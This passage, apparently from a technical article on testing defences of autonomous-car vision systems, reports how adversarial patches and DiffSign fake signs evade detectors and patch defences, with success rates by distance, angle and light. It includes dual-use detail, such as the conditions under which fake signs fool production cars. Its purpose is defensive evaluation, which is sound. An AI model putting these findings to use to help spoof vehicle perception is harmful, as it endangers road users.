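They also tried three patch defences, and none combined good protection with good detection of real signs. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded in 83% of cases, about the same as the 82.2% it achieved on stop signs in simulation with no defence. NAPGuard therefore probably gave no protection. The attack succeeded in 58% of cases with SAC and 44% with NutNet. With NutNet, however, the detector found only 4% of real signs, so a car using it would accept a fake sign 11 times as often as a real one.

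Ma and colleagues say this happens because their pictures resemble real signs, so a defence masks both or neither. NutNet's effect on clean images had already differed between its developers' tests and the benchmark. In the tests for *AntiStyler*, NutNet lowered mean AP on everyday photographs by 2 to 9 points, depending on the detector and the images. An engineer who plans to use NutNet should check its effect on ordinary signs before testing any attack.

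ContraNet, a different kind of defence, did better on some of the pictures. It checks whether an image's content fits the network's label. It caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even where people might not be able to read it. Ma and colleagues suggest making sign recognition rely more on text. An attacker would then have to include readable words or numbers, which would also make the fake obvious to people.

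The paper does not describe adjusting the pictures to any of these defences. NAPGuard therefore failed against an attacker who may not have known about it, and an attacker who adapted to it would be unlikely to do worse.

### Printing, distance, angle and light

One reasonable objection is that attacks are easier in digital images than on the road. A printed patch loses some of its colours, and it looks smaller from a distance and different from every angle. An adaptive patch has to fool both the network and the defence under all these conditions, which should be harder than fooling them in one digital image.

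Physical tests by Zheng and colleagues support part of this. They took 540 photographs of printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 m, from different angles and at five light levels. The average precision (AP) for detecting people rose from 60 to 85 as distance increased, so the patches were already losing their effect at distances well short of the 15 m at which a car has to brake from 50 km/h. Stronger light also weakened the attacks.

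However, AP with the defences was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. This favours the attacker, because a car approaching a sign 3 m to the side of its path stays within that range until it is about 5 m away, and would have made every important decision by then.

The 18 photographs per patch also leave many combinations of distance, light and angle untested, since three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before counting the angles. The adaptive tests were separate from the photographs, so they don't show how much of an adaptive patch's advantage remains after printing.

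Distance hindered DiffSign much less. Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 m. At 25 to 30 m, on a sunny day with the camera head-on, the fake stop sign fooled six of seven detectors in 62% to 100% of frames. It fooled the seventh, YOLOv4, in 17%.

Darkness had a clearer effect on the fake stop sign, which worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The fake speed limit hardly changed, from 97.7% to 96.6%. Even the lower rate may be enough for an attack, because some production cars store a sign after detecting it once. In drives past the posters, two production cars showed the fake sign in 97% of runs, although the researchers had no access to either car's network.

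Earlier attacks of this kind ran into physical limits. In a driving simulation, three older versions never made the car stop, because the detector recognised them too late for the car to react. DiffSign made it stop in all ten runs, so some of the limits that protected cars were specific to the older attacks. Light attacks have made similar progress, as the infrared reflections described earlier worked on a camera in a moving car.

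Printing, distance and darkness make attacks less reliable, and a carmaker can reasonably account for that when estimating risk. But they are a poor reason to skip adaptive testing, because they also weaken the defence. In the *AntiStyler* tests on Superstore, a collection of photographs of real patches, every defence lowered detection on clean images, and only AntiStyler improved detection under attack.

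### What a credible adaptive test reports

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a long checklist for testing defences, and warns that following it blindly is likely to do more harm than good. For an input-level defence in a car, a shorter list covers the essentials:

- **The attacker's knowledge.** Results for an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, one who knows the method, and one who knows its weights and threshold.
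- **Joint success.** The share of objects on which the network is wrong and no alarm sounds. An object counts as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it, since two attacks that each work on a different half of the signs leave none of them safe.
- **The cost on clean recordings.** The false alarm rate at the threshold used in the car, and the AP for each object class with the defence on and off. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, which allows comparison between papers but is far too many alarms for a car.
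- **Proof that the attack works.** Its success with the defence switched off, and whether it finds planted examples.
- **Failed attempts.** Which attacks the testers tried, how long they ran them, and how they dealt with randomness or missing gradients.
- **Physical tests of the adaptive attack itself.** Printed or projected versions at the distances where the car has to decide, by day and at night, with the car's own camera and detector.
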